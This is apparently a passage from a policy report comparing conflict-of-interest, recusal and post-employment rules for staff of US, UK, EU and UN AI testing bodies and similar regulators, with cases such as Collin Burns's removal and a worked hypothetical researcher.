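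The groups argued that Snabe's conflict was too serious to mitigate. Their case is reasonable, because the rule they quote requires the absence of a conflict, while the Commission spoke of safeguards to limit the risk of one. The Commission could reply that suspending Snabe's outside roles removes the conflict before the duties begin. That answer would be much easier to accept if the Commission had published a full list of the roles and explained what happened to the one at Siemens.

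The Commission did not reply to the letter for three months. According to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026), the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked the Commission to reply. The four complainants were Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, The Good Lobby and LobbyControl. On 12 November the Ombudsman published a case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), which covers both the alleged conflict of interest and the Commission's openness about it.

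The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend changes but can't cancel the appointment. The envoy's term ends in March 2027, so a finding could also come too late to affect most of his work. The Commission could resolve much of the dispute sooner by publishing Snabe's declaration and the conditions he accepted, as the British government eventually did for Clifford.

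## Moves between the institutes and AI companies, 2025–2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, to run the US centre, but he lost the post within days. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, had left in 2025 and later joined Anthropic. American law has rules on what recruits bring from AI developers and what departing officials can take to them, but no official publicly cited any of these rules when Burns lost the job, and the rules did not prevent Kelly from joining Anthropic.

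### Four accounts of Collin Burns's removal

Burns had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. The Commerce Department chose him while the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

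Mitchell (2026) reported the Commerce Department's version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, repeated The Washington Post's account, which was different. In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) reported what unnamed officials had been telling journalists. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, gave another version in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

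| Account | Had Burns started? | Who ended it? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, in Mitchell | No, he was still going through onboarding | The department | It had decided to choose somebody else |
| The Washington Post, in MeriTalk | Yes | The White House | It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic |
| Unnamed officials, in Goldman | Yes, days earlier | Not stated | Nobody had told them about the appointment |
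| Khanna's letter | Yes, four days earlier | The White House | Many people blamed hostility to Anthropic |

The main factual disagreement is over whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell's article originally described him as leaving the centre, according to a note beneath it. The explanations are easier to reconcile. White House officials could have learned of the appointment late and objected when they saw where Burns had worked, and the department could then have picked a replacement. The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but did not explain why it had changed its decision.

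No official in these accounts cites a conflict-of-interest rule or mentions a recusal or waiver that Burns had refused. The known evidence therefore points to an objection to Anthropic.

### Whether Burns gave up shares

The report that Burns gave up Anthropic shares to take the job comes from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the White House science office. Burns, Anthropic and the Commerce Department do not appear to have confirmed it, and the four accounts in the table don't mention shares. Ball later moved to a developer himself, telling Axios in June that he was joining OpenAI (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

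The claim is plausible, but "gave up" could mean either that Burns lost only his unvested shares, as would normally happen when he resigned, or that he also disposed of his vested ones. If Anthropic had granted him shares when he joined and they vested evenly over four years, about a third would have vested by April 2026 and the rest would have lapsed. He would still have had a financial conflict unless he sold or surrendered the vested third.

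Anthropic was still a private company in April, so if Burns had kept even one share, section 208 would have barred him from testing its models or supervising the people who did, unless he got a waiver. If he did dispose of everything, he removed the financial conflict completely, but he may have given up a very large amount of money.

### An objection that divestment could not cure

Even if Burns had sold everything, the one-year impartiality rule might have barred him from working on matters involving Anthropic until about spring 2027, unless an ethics official authorised him to take part.

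A year's recusal would have been a serious drawback in a director, because a deputy would have had to oversee the centre's most sensitive test, that of Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws and was one of the government's main concerns that spring. An official could reasonably have turned Burns down because of the recusal, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

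A recruit can satisfy a conflict rule by selling the shares, waiting out the year or handing certain decisions to a colleague. None of these steps answers an objection to having worked at an unpopular company, and that objection lasts only as long as the company is unpopular. In April Trump told CNBC that Anthropic was "shaping up". By September, though Burns's employment history had not changed, Lutnick was describing the company as back on the right side, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), and he introduced one of its founders to a room of G20 ministers.

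The administration also did not object to everyone with an Anthropic connection. Paul Christiano, a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024, was still the centre's head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His case differs from Burns's because he had already left the trust and did not run the centre. A written decision on Burns would have shown whether these differences mattered.

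Governments are entitled to choose directors they trust, but if the reason was political, calling it a conflict of interest would misleadingly suggest that an ethics official had looked at Burns's finances and found a problem.

### Chris Fall's three months

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no obvious conflict of interest involving an AI developer. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May, soon after he took over, the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

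Fall resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. Khanna wrote in his letter, citing press reports, that the White House had ousted Fall. The department's April statement had praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and called him the next director, but did not mention a temporary role. That doesn't disprove the official's explanation, but the department could have avoided the dispute by announcing an end date at the start.

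Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in November.

### Reporting to the White House

The White House became more involved in the centre during the same months. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around April, about when Burns lost the job, Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The three senior officials the administration planned to move from the centre would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

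In May the Commerce Department removed from its website a section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, as Transformer reported. By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. That is consistent with the Burns affair, in which officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment. ABC News reported that supporters of the change also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre would benefit from both. Transformer found that it had little influence on the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although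 its staff appear to have tested the technology only days before.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down test findings to please the technology industry. An administration in dispute with a developer could instead want the findings to look worse. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, warned in Goldman's article that evaluations could become a political tool.

Members of both parties have objected to the ban on publishing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency needed to do some work in secret, but asked them to let the centre publish what it could, partly because it used its public reports to warn American companies about security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna asked the department to justify the ban by 1 September.

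Declarations of interests cannot deal with this kind of pressure. A tester whose superiors tell them to hold back a report may own no shares in the company, have no friends there and not want a job there. Their declaration would be complete and accurate, but the report would still be withheld. Recusal would make things worse if it excluded the only people willing to resist the instruction.

Congress could protect the testers more directly. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Transformer argued that this would help insulate the centre from political influence. The publication disclosed that its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has a long-standing interest in AI safety policy.

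A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a White House adviser from delaying a report. To prevent such delays, the law would have to require the centre to publish its results by a fixed deadline, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. It could also give the director a fixed term and require written reasons for an early dismissal. The president might challenge limits on dismissal in court, so the duty to publish looks like the safer protection.

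### American limits on the next job

Section 208's recusal requirement applies to American officials once they are negotiating for a job, and ethics rules extend it to earlier steps, such as sending a company an unsolicited CV. If the company doesn't respond, the recusal normally ends after two months. Officials who file public financial reports must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations. Researchers who file confidential reports, or none, have no such general duty, so their managers may learn of the talks only when the researchers ask to come off a test.

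After they leave, section 207 of the same title limits how they may represent a new employer to the government. It is a criminal law, like section 208, and has three main parts that could affect former staff of the US centre:

- A former employee may never try to influence the government on the new employer's behalf over a particular matter involving specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially. Someone who tested an OpenAI model could not join OpenAI and then contact the centre to dispute the result.
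- For two years, the same applies to matters that were under their official responsibility during their last year, even if they did no work on them. This mainly affects managers.
- For one year, senior employees may not contact their former department to seek official action for somebody else on any subject. The test is usually basic pay, with a threshold of about $195,000 in 2025, so it probably excludes most researchers.

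Section 207 does not stop anyone from taking a job, and it generally allows former officials to help their new employer behind the scenes. In their first week at a developer, a former tester could explain how the government's tests work and which weaknesses those tests tend to miss, as long as they did not reveal protected information. They could also contact the centre solely to provide scientific or technical information, if they followed procedures the agency accepted.

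It can be hard to tell whether a test of next year's model is a new matter, which a former tester could discuss with the centre, or part of the same long-running agreement between the centre and the company. Ethics officials look at whether the facts, parties and confidential information are the same, and how much time has passed. The centre could tell staff in advance whether it treats each test as a separate matter.

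Another American law bars officials from taking pay from a contractor for a year if they had certain roles in contracts worth more than $10 million. A voluntary agreement to test a model is not a purchase of that kind, so an official who saw several companies' unreleased models could face a looser limit than one who bought office equipment on a large scale.

### The British rules since October 2025

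Britain's business appointment rules allow the government to delay a departing official's next job or attach conditions to it. The rules apply for up to two years after someone leaves the civil service. The most senior officials must apply before accepting any outside job. Others must apply if the job raises one of several concerns, such as past official dealings with the employer or access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The last concern would clearly arise if a tester who had seen an unreleased Google model wanted to join OpenAI.

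The government can approve the job, impose a waiting period or restrict what the person does. Typical conditions ban using privileged information and lobbying the government. They could also keep a former tester off particular projects, though a department would find it hard to check whether the company complied.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials wanted to take after leaving government, until the government abolished it on 13 October 2025. The committee published its advice but could not punish people who ignored it. The prime minister's ethics adviser took over the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those of senior officials and special advisers. The government also said it would ask ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance money.

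The change probably makes little difference to the AI Security Institute. Departments, not ACOBA, already decided most cases below the top grades, which would include those of the institute's researchers. The institute's director may also be too junior for the commission to be involved. In that case, the Cabinet Office, which now employs the institute's staff, would decide whether they could join a developer and on what conditions. Departments publish summaries of decisions about some senior officials, but outsiders are unlikely to see a decision about a researcher.

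For the institute's chair and advisory board, the terms of appointment matter more than the civil service rules on later employment, because appointees to public bodies generally follow the rules set by their own body.

### The European duty to notify

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires former officials to tell their institution before starting any job, paid or unpaid, within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or impose conditions if it relates to the person's work during their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. If the institution doesn't respond within 30 working days, it is deemed to have consented. The duty also applies, with some differences, to temporary and contract staff.

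An AI Office employee who had assessed Anthropic's compliance with the AI Act and wanted to join Anthropic would have to notify the Commission. Because the office can fine developers, the Commission would have a much stronger reason to refuse permission than a body whose testing is voluntary. In principle, former senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old colleagues about matters they were responsible for. The institutions publish annual information about these senior officials' cases, but not about every researcher's.

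| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a researcher need approval? | No | Yes, if the job raises a listed concern | They must notify, and the Commission may object |
| Can the government stop the move? | No general power | It can impose a delay | Yes, within the two-year period |
| Main limit afterwards | Representing the employer to the government | Conditions chosen for the case | Conditions chosen for the case |
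| Longest limit | Permanent for matters the person worked on | Two years | Two years, apart from confidentiality |
| Would the public see the decision? | Usually no decision to publish | Unlikely for a researcher | Unlikely for a researcher |

The European rule is the strongest on paper because the Commission can refuse permission for a move. The American rule is more predictable because its limits are set in law, but it leaves the largest gap for AI testing. It regulates what former officials say to the government, while a rival developer would mainly want to know what they learned while working there.

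### Documented departures

Kelly's move is the clearest case of a director joining a company whose models the centre had tested. She became director in February 2024 and oversaw the agreements that gave the centre early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. She left on 5 February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025), and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments".

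No conditions on the move appear to have been published, and American law did not require any. Section 207 would still have applied. If Kelly worked personally on the Anthropic agreement, as seems likely, she can never represent the company to the government about it. The ban lasts until February 2027 for matters that were only under her responsibility in her last year. If her pay made her a senior employee, she also could not lobby her old department for the company until February 2026. She could advise colleagues at Anthropic privately throughout.

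There is no evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic while she was director, and the centre signed with OpenAI at the same time as with Anthropic. The change of president gave her an obvious reason to leave. But the move damaged the centre's reputation. Goldman counted it among several hires of former Biden officials that may have worsened relations between Anthropic and Trump's advisers. Kelly's later job may therefore have contributed to the hostility Burns met a year later, although she does not appear to have broken any rule.

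Britain published the conditions for a comparable case, Rishi Sunak's part-time roles as an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Sunak had founded the UK institute as prime minister. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments released its advice on the roles in October 2025, days before it closed. He could not use privileged information from office, and could not lobby the British government for the companies or advise them on its contracts until two years after he had left Downing Street. The restrictions on lobbying and contract advice ended in July 2026, nine months after the announcement. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

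Matt Clifford, former vice-chair of the institute's advisory board, was the next prominent British figure to join Anthropic. The conditions officials published for him covered ARIA, the research agency he was still chairing, but not what he had learned at the institute.

Moves by ordinary researchers are much harder to trace. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, found some on LinkedIn and elsewhere, mostly into government or between public bodies. Simon Möller joined the AI Office from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK institute. At least two people went from the AI Office to the UK institute that year. Moves between public bodies create fewer conflicts than a move to a developer, though someone could still share one body's confidential results with the other.

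The institutes could publish how many technical staff leave for an AI developer each year and how many of them accept conditions. Without those totals, readers can learn very little from the few famous cases about how common such moves are.

### The case for stricter limits

Testers see information that competitors would pay for. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the American agreements allow the centre to evaluate models before release. A tester may learn what an unreleased model can do, where its safeguards fail and roughly when it will appear. Trade secrets law and confidentiality agreements forbid testers to pass this on, but if they start work on a competing model the following week, even advice they give in good faith may draw on it.

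A tester's new employer could also learn the government's testing methods. A developer that knew which questions an institute asked might train its model to answer those questions safely without making it safer in general. This concern applies even when the tester joins a company whose models they never tested, and the American rules on representation do not address it.

The hope of a later job with an AI developer can also affect a tester's judgement before they leave, as it seems to have done for the American patent examiners. A waiting period may weaken this temptation by delaying the job's benefits, but only partly, because a well-paid job is still attractive six months later.

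Companies also have an interest in strict rules. The British and American bodies depend on developers to share models voluntarily, and a developer might share less if it expected the people testing its models to join a rival. Limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving could therefore help the institutes get the access they need.

### The case against them

Stricter limits would apply to bodies that already struggle to recruit. The AI Office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with a tax advantage, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading developers could easily earn more than $1 million a year. An unpaid six-month wait before a $1 million job would cost a researcher $500,000, or more than four years' salary at the top of the AI Office's range. Few people would accept that condition for a job they planned to keep for two years.

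The AI Office has trouble hiring for reasons besides pay. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Transformer that candidates took other jobs while waiting for the Commission to decide. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. The office had still not filled its lead scientific adviser post about nine months after applications closed. Another restriction would give strong candidates one more reason to give up.

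The UK institute can pay more than the normal civil service scale and hire people of most nationalities for many technical roles, so it has more room to impose limits on staff. The US centre has the least room to do so. By Transformer's count, it had less than a third of the UK institute's staff, and losing a few good candidates could leave it unable to test some kinds of risk.

People who expect to return to industry often have the most recent knowledge. A rule that kept them out would favour recruits who planned to stay in government or go back to universities. Some of those recruits would be excellent, but there may be too few of them, and someone who has worked as a tester at a developer can show institute colleagues what a serious safety test requires.

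Burns's experience may deter recruits more than a clear rule would. Researchers can plan for six months away from competing projects, but not for losing a directorship after four days because the White House dislikes their last employer, especially if they have already given up their shares.

### A narrower restriction

A paid waiting period would protect most of the confidential information at a reasonable cost. For six months, a former tester could not work on models or safety tests at any developer, but could teach, publish research the institute had cleared, or do other work. Leading developers now replace their models so often that much of what the tester knew about an unreleased model would be public or out of date by the end of that period. Knowledge of the institute's test methods would stay useful longer, so the institute would still have to change its test questions regularly.

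The UK institute could afford to pay departing staff their full salary during a six-month wait before they join a developer. Its top rate below the senior leadership is £145,000 a year, so six months' pay would be £72,500 before pension and other costs. Ten leavers at that rate would cost £725,000, a little over 1% of an annual budget of roughly £60 million. The payments would take up a larger share of the American centre's budget, and Congress might have to authorise them. Even with full government pay, some recruits would object to losing six months of a developer's salary, so an institute should apply the wait only to people who have recently seen confidential material.

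The period before resignation needs a simpler rule. Testers at every grade should have to report serious job talks with a developer within a few days, and managers should then remove their access to unreleased models from that developer and its rivals. Extending the American three-day notice to junior staff would add almost no burden, and it would apply while they could still influence a test.

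## One researcher's interests under seven sets of rules

A hypothetical researcher left an AI developer 18 months ago and still owns $200,000 of its shares, which have no public market. The researcher's spouse works for a second developer. A foundation pays for some of the researcher's academic work, and the foundation's main donor owns part of a third developer. The researcher's first task in a new public role is to test the former employer's latest model.

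The outcome depends heavily on which public body the researcher has joined. At the US centre, they could start the test as soon as they sold the shares. At the European food agency, EFSA, they probably could not join the relevant panel while their spouse kept the job.

The table applies the rules described in earlier sections, in their current versions. For the FDA, the NRC, EMA and EFSA, the developers become companies that the agency regulates, and the model becomes a new drug, reactor or food product. Some details of the case need fixing first:

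- The former employer gave the researcher the shares as ordinary pay, with no special deal on departure.
- The spouse earns a salary and owns no shares in the second company.
- The grant supports university research, not the public job.
- The FDA employee reviews drugs and files a confidential financial report. The NRC employee is a senior engineer in the office that licenses reactors.
- The Commission has asked the EU panel member to carry out the test.

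"Discretionary" marks an answer that depends on an official's judgement, and "unpublished" marks one that depends on rules the public can't read.

| Role | Must declare | Must sell | Off limits, and for how long | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute employee | Past job, shares, spouse's job, and the grant if relevant | Nothing automatically (discretionary) | Former employer's model while the shares create an actual conflict; anything else is discretionary | Line manager, with a second check; any extra institute rules are unpublished | Nothing, below the senior grades |
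| US centre employee | Shares and spouse's employer, if the post requires a form | Nothing, unless the agency orders a sale (discretionary) | Former employer's model until the shares are gone, and rivals' models if the result would affect those shares; spouse's employer's model without permission (discretionary) | Ethics official; appointing official for a waiver | Nothing, unless the researcher gets a waiver |
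| EU panel member | Past job, shares, spouse's job, grant | No set rule (discretionary) | No set tasks or period (discretionary) | AI Office | The declaration, but not the decision |
| FDA employee | Shares and spouse's employer | Nothing, unless recusal would remove central duties (discretionary) | Former employer's drugs until the shares are gone; spouse's employer's drugs without permission (discretionary) | FDA ethics office | Nothing |
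| NRC employee | Shares and spouse's employer | All the shares, within 90 days | Former employer's reactors until the sale; spouse's employer's reactors without permission (discretionary) | NRC lawyers; the chairman for a waiver | Which posts the ban covers, but nothing about the person |
| EMA expert | Past job, shares, spouse's job | All the shares, before any work | Former employer's medicines for 18 more months; spouse's employer's medicines while the job lasts | EMA staff, using a published table | The declaration, CV and any restrictions in committee minutes |
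| EFSA expert | Past job, shares, spouse's job, grant | All the shares, before joining | The whole panel for six more months because of the past job, and until two years after the spouse leaves theirs | An EFSA officer, with a check by its lawyers | The declaration, and yearly totals of conflicts prevented |

### Selling the shares

EMA, EFSA and the NRC would all make the researcher sell. The European Medicines Agency's (2024) policy, adopted that December and in force from May 2025, bars experts with any current financial interest in a drug company from the agency's work. The policy lists stock options and restricted stock units as well as ordinary shares, so an expert who held only unvested units would still be barred.

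EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) similarly bans current investments in the food industry. EFSA can sometimes grant a waiver to a working group member when it can't find another suitable expert, but never to someone who holds shares in a company affected by its work.

An NRC employee would be allowed to start work before selling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) rule gives new staff 90 days to sell, during which they must stay out of matters that affect the shares. The chairman can extend the period for undue hardship, or grant a waiver to keep the shares if legal constraints prevent a sale. The waiver could matter a lot for private shares, because the company's own rules may stop the holder from selling. An employee who got it would still have to stay out of matters involving the company unless they got a separate waiver under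 federal conflict-of-interest law.

The NRC's ban also depends on grade. Its list of covered posts, updated in August 2026, includes everyone at grades 14 and 15 in the office that licenses reactors, but not ordinary engineers at grade 13. A grade 13 engineer could therefore keep the $200,000 and rely on recusal, even if they did much of the detailed work on other companies' reactors. Resident inspectors, who work at the plants, are on the list whatever their grade.

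An FDA exception would let the researcher keep shares that came as pay. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet*, it applies only if the holding would not force the employee out of duties that are "critical or central" to the job. A reviewer whose first assignment is the former employer's drug might fail that test. The agency could give the drug to another reviewer or tell the researcher to sell, and the choice would probably depend on how many of the company's products the team handles.

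An FDA employee told to sell shares can also comply by transferring them to anyone except a spouse or minor child. The researcher could give them to an adult daughter and still review the drug. This is a weakness in the rule, since most parents would care whether a child gained or lost $200,000. EMA counts the interests of the researcher's parents and of children of any age, so the daughter's shares would keep the researcher from working on any of the company's medicines.

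The US centre doesn't automatically require the researcher to sell the shares, but keeping them could bar the researcher from most of its tests, including those of rivals' models. In practice, the researcher would either sell or move to general research on testing methods.

In Britain, the manager could give the test to a colleague. The researcher could then keep the shares and test other developers' models, if the manager saw no conflict in that. This outcome is the easiest for the researcher, but it gives the least protection against the researcher's financial interest in a rival's failure.

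Former employees who hold private shares have often signed an agreement with the company that limits when and to whom they can sell. Read literally, the European Commission's call for applications to the EU panel would exclude this researcher because of that agreement, whatever the shares are worth, while the regulation would let the AI Office decide whether the agreement mattered.

### Eighteen months after leaving

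If the researcher sells everything on the first day, the past job would not keep them from the first task at the three American agencies, because the one-year impartiality period ended six months ago.

EMA would keep the researcher off the former employer's medicines for another 18 months, since its restriction lasts three years, but they could work on other companies' medicines straight away. EFSA's restriction lasts two years, but it bars a former industry employee from the panel completely. After another six months, the past job would no longer stop the researcher from joining the panel and assessing the former employer's products, though they could not chair it until five years after leaving the company.

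EMA's approach would suit an AI testing body better. A former employee's loyalties and grudges are likely to be strongest towards the company they left, and a small team would struggle if it also had to exclude that person from every other test. Three years may be longer than necessary in a field where models change quickly, but one year looks short if the model being tested was already in development when the researcher left.

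AI institutes could also use EFSA's rule that assessing one's own work is a conflict. If that work is the only or main subject of the assessment, the expert can't take part, however long ago they did it. A researcher who designed a model's safeguards should not test them, even after selling the shares and waiting three years. The rule would be harder to apply in AI than in food safety, because a new model may reuse training data or methods from several earlier ones. A manager could start by asking which parts of the model the researcher had worked on.

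Both European agencies can still draw on the researcher's knowledge during these periods. EFSA can invite an excluded person as a "hearing expert", who may present information and answer questions but can't draft the opinion, join the discussion of it or vote. EMA has a similar role for expert witnesses, but only for cases where few people have the knowledge it needs. At an AI institute, the researcher could likewise explain to colleagues how the former employer's safeguards usually work, subject to any duty of confidentiality, and then leave them to run the test and write the report.

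### The spouse's job

The seven sets of rules differ most on the spouse's job. EFSA extends its ban on current industry jobs to an expert's spouse if the spouse's job overlaps with the panel's subject. For example, if the spouse's employer makes food additives, the researcher can't sit on the additives panel until two years after the spouse leaves. The researcher could still join a panel on an unrelated subject, such as animal welfare, if nothing else disqualified them.

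EMA's rules are much milder. The researcher must avoid all medicines from the spouse's employer, but only until the day the spouse leaves. The American agencies would normally require an ethics official's permission before the researcher worked on a matter involving that employer. The British manager and the AI Office would each make their own judgement.

Most of these rules concentrate on work involving the spouse's own employer. The first task here involves a rival, and the spouse's employer might gain customers if the rival's model did badly. EMA's restriction for family members doesn't cover competing products, but its restrictions for some of an expert's own interests do. A scientist currently running a company's clinical trial, for instance, can't work on any other medicine for the same condition. Applying the same principle to spouses would be sensible, given that the Commission lost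 the Hopveus case over an expert's role in a rival product.

The answer would change at several agencies if the spouse's employer also paid in restricted stock units. Section 208 would treat those units as the researcher's own. If the test result would affect the spouse's company, section 208 could then bar the researcher from the first task at the US centre, even after the researcher had sold every share in the former employer. The FDA would let the spouse keep units earned through the job, on the same terms as the researcher's shares.

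The NRC's ban covers spouses and extends to "contingent ownership interests", which probably include unvested units. The spouse cannot sell unvested units, so the couple would need the chairman's waiver, or the spouse would have to give up part of their pay. A rule like the NRC's could easily decide whether an AI worker whose spouse also works in AI takes a government job.

### The donor's stake

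Most of these systems miss the donor's stake in the third company. Several would collect some information about the grant, but none includes a specific question for the researcher about what the foundation's donors own.

The EU panel's form comes closest, because it covers research support from nonprofits with an interest in AI. The researcher would name the foundation, and an official who knew about its main donor could make the connection. A British manager might learn of the grant through the rule on declaring outside work or the general category for other interests. On the American forms, the researcher could leave out a grant paid to the university.

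EMA counts research funding only when it comes from a company, but its definition of a company is unusually broad. It includes any person who owns a majority of a drug company or has significant influence over its decisions, so a grant directly from such a donor would count. It is less clear whether the grant would count if it passed through a foundation. A donor with a small stake and no influence would fall outside the definition.

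EFSA would instead apply its 25% cap on private research money, counting two years of funding in the panel's field. In EFSA's example, €60,000 of private money in a €200,000 budget is 30%, which is too much, while €40,000 is 20% and acceptable. The decision does not specify whether a charitable foundation is a private source. If it is, a large grant would keep the researcher off the panel even if the donor's wealth came from an industry unrelated to food, such as shipping.

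The donor's stake is the weakest of the researcher's ties, and the researcher may not know about it. But the researcher may want the foundation to renew the grant, and could reasonably worry about publishing a damaging report on a company its main donor has backed. The concern is greatest when the researcher tests that company's model, and most of these systems would not alert a manager beforehand.

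An institute could keep one list of the main foundations that pay for AI safety research, with their major donors' known stakes in developers. This would be better than asking researchers to investigate their funders' investments, because each person would find different information. Staff would only have to tick the foundations that had supported them in the past five years. The institute could then use a percentage threshold like EFSA's to decide when a grant was large enough to require recusal, because a small travel grant should not keep a researcher off a test.

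### Checks on the answers

All of these results assume the researcher fills in the form honestly. EFSA is the only one of the seven bodies whose published rules require regular random checks of the facts and publication of the results. It must check a sample of declarations twice a year and can ask an expert for their tax return. An expert who leaves out an interest that would have been a conflict can receive a reprimand, a suspension or a ban of up to ten years. If EFSA suspends or dismisses someone, it must also review the scientific work they contributed to.

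That last step would be useful for AI testing. If an institute found that a tester held undisclosed shares in a developer, disciplining the tester would not show whether the test report was reliable. Someone else would need to check which results the tester had chosen to pursue, and perhaps repeat part of the test. The developer might have replaced the model by then, so the institute would need to have kept good records from the start.

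EMA and EFSA also publish tables that would let the researcher work out most of the answer before resigning from a university post or selling any shares. Someone considering the UK institute or the EU panel would have to ask an official and wait. This is unfortunate for bodies that recruit from such a small group of people, and they could publish a few worked cases like this one with little effort.

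### Other institutes and the UN panel

In 2024, Japan set up an AI safety institute in a state technology agency, South Korea in a government-funded research institute, Singapore in a university centre and Canada in a federal department. The researcher's obligations would therefore start with the host organisation's rules, which might be a university's policy in Singapore and civil service rules in Canada. A fair comparison would have to cover both those rules and any that the institutes have added.

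The United Nations has its own 40-member scientific panel, which assesses AI research for governments. The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lists independence among the panel's guiding principles. A July draft from the United Nations (2025) would have required every candidate to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones. Those disclosures to UN officials would not necessarily have been public.

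The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives the public short biographies of the members and mentions that some have a private-sector background. The invented researcher's biography might include the former employer but would probably not mention the shares, the spouse's job or the grant.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no declarations of members' individual interests in the panel's first report. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of industry control. They recommended publishing full declarations for every member and creating a permanent committee with rules on recusal. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body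 that proposed the panel.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU panel. The European Commission must publish his declaration of interests because of his EU role, so anyone can check the interests of the UN panel's co-chair.
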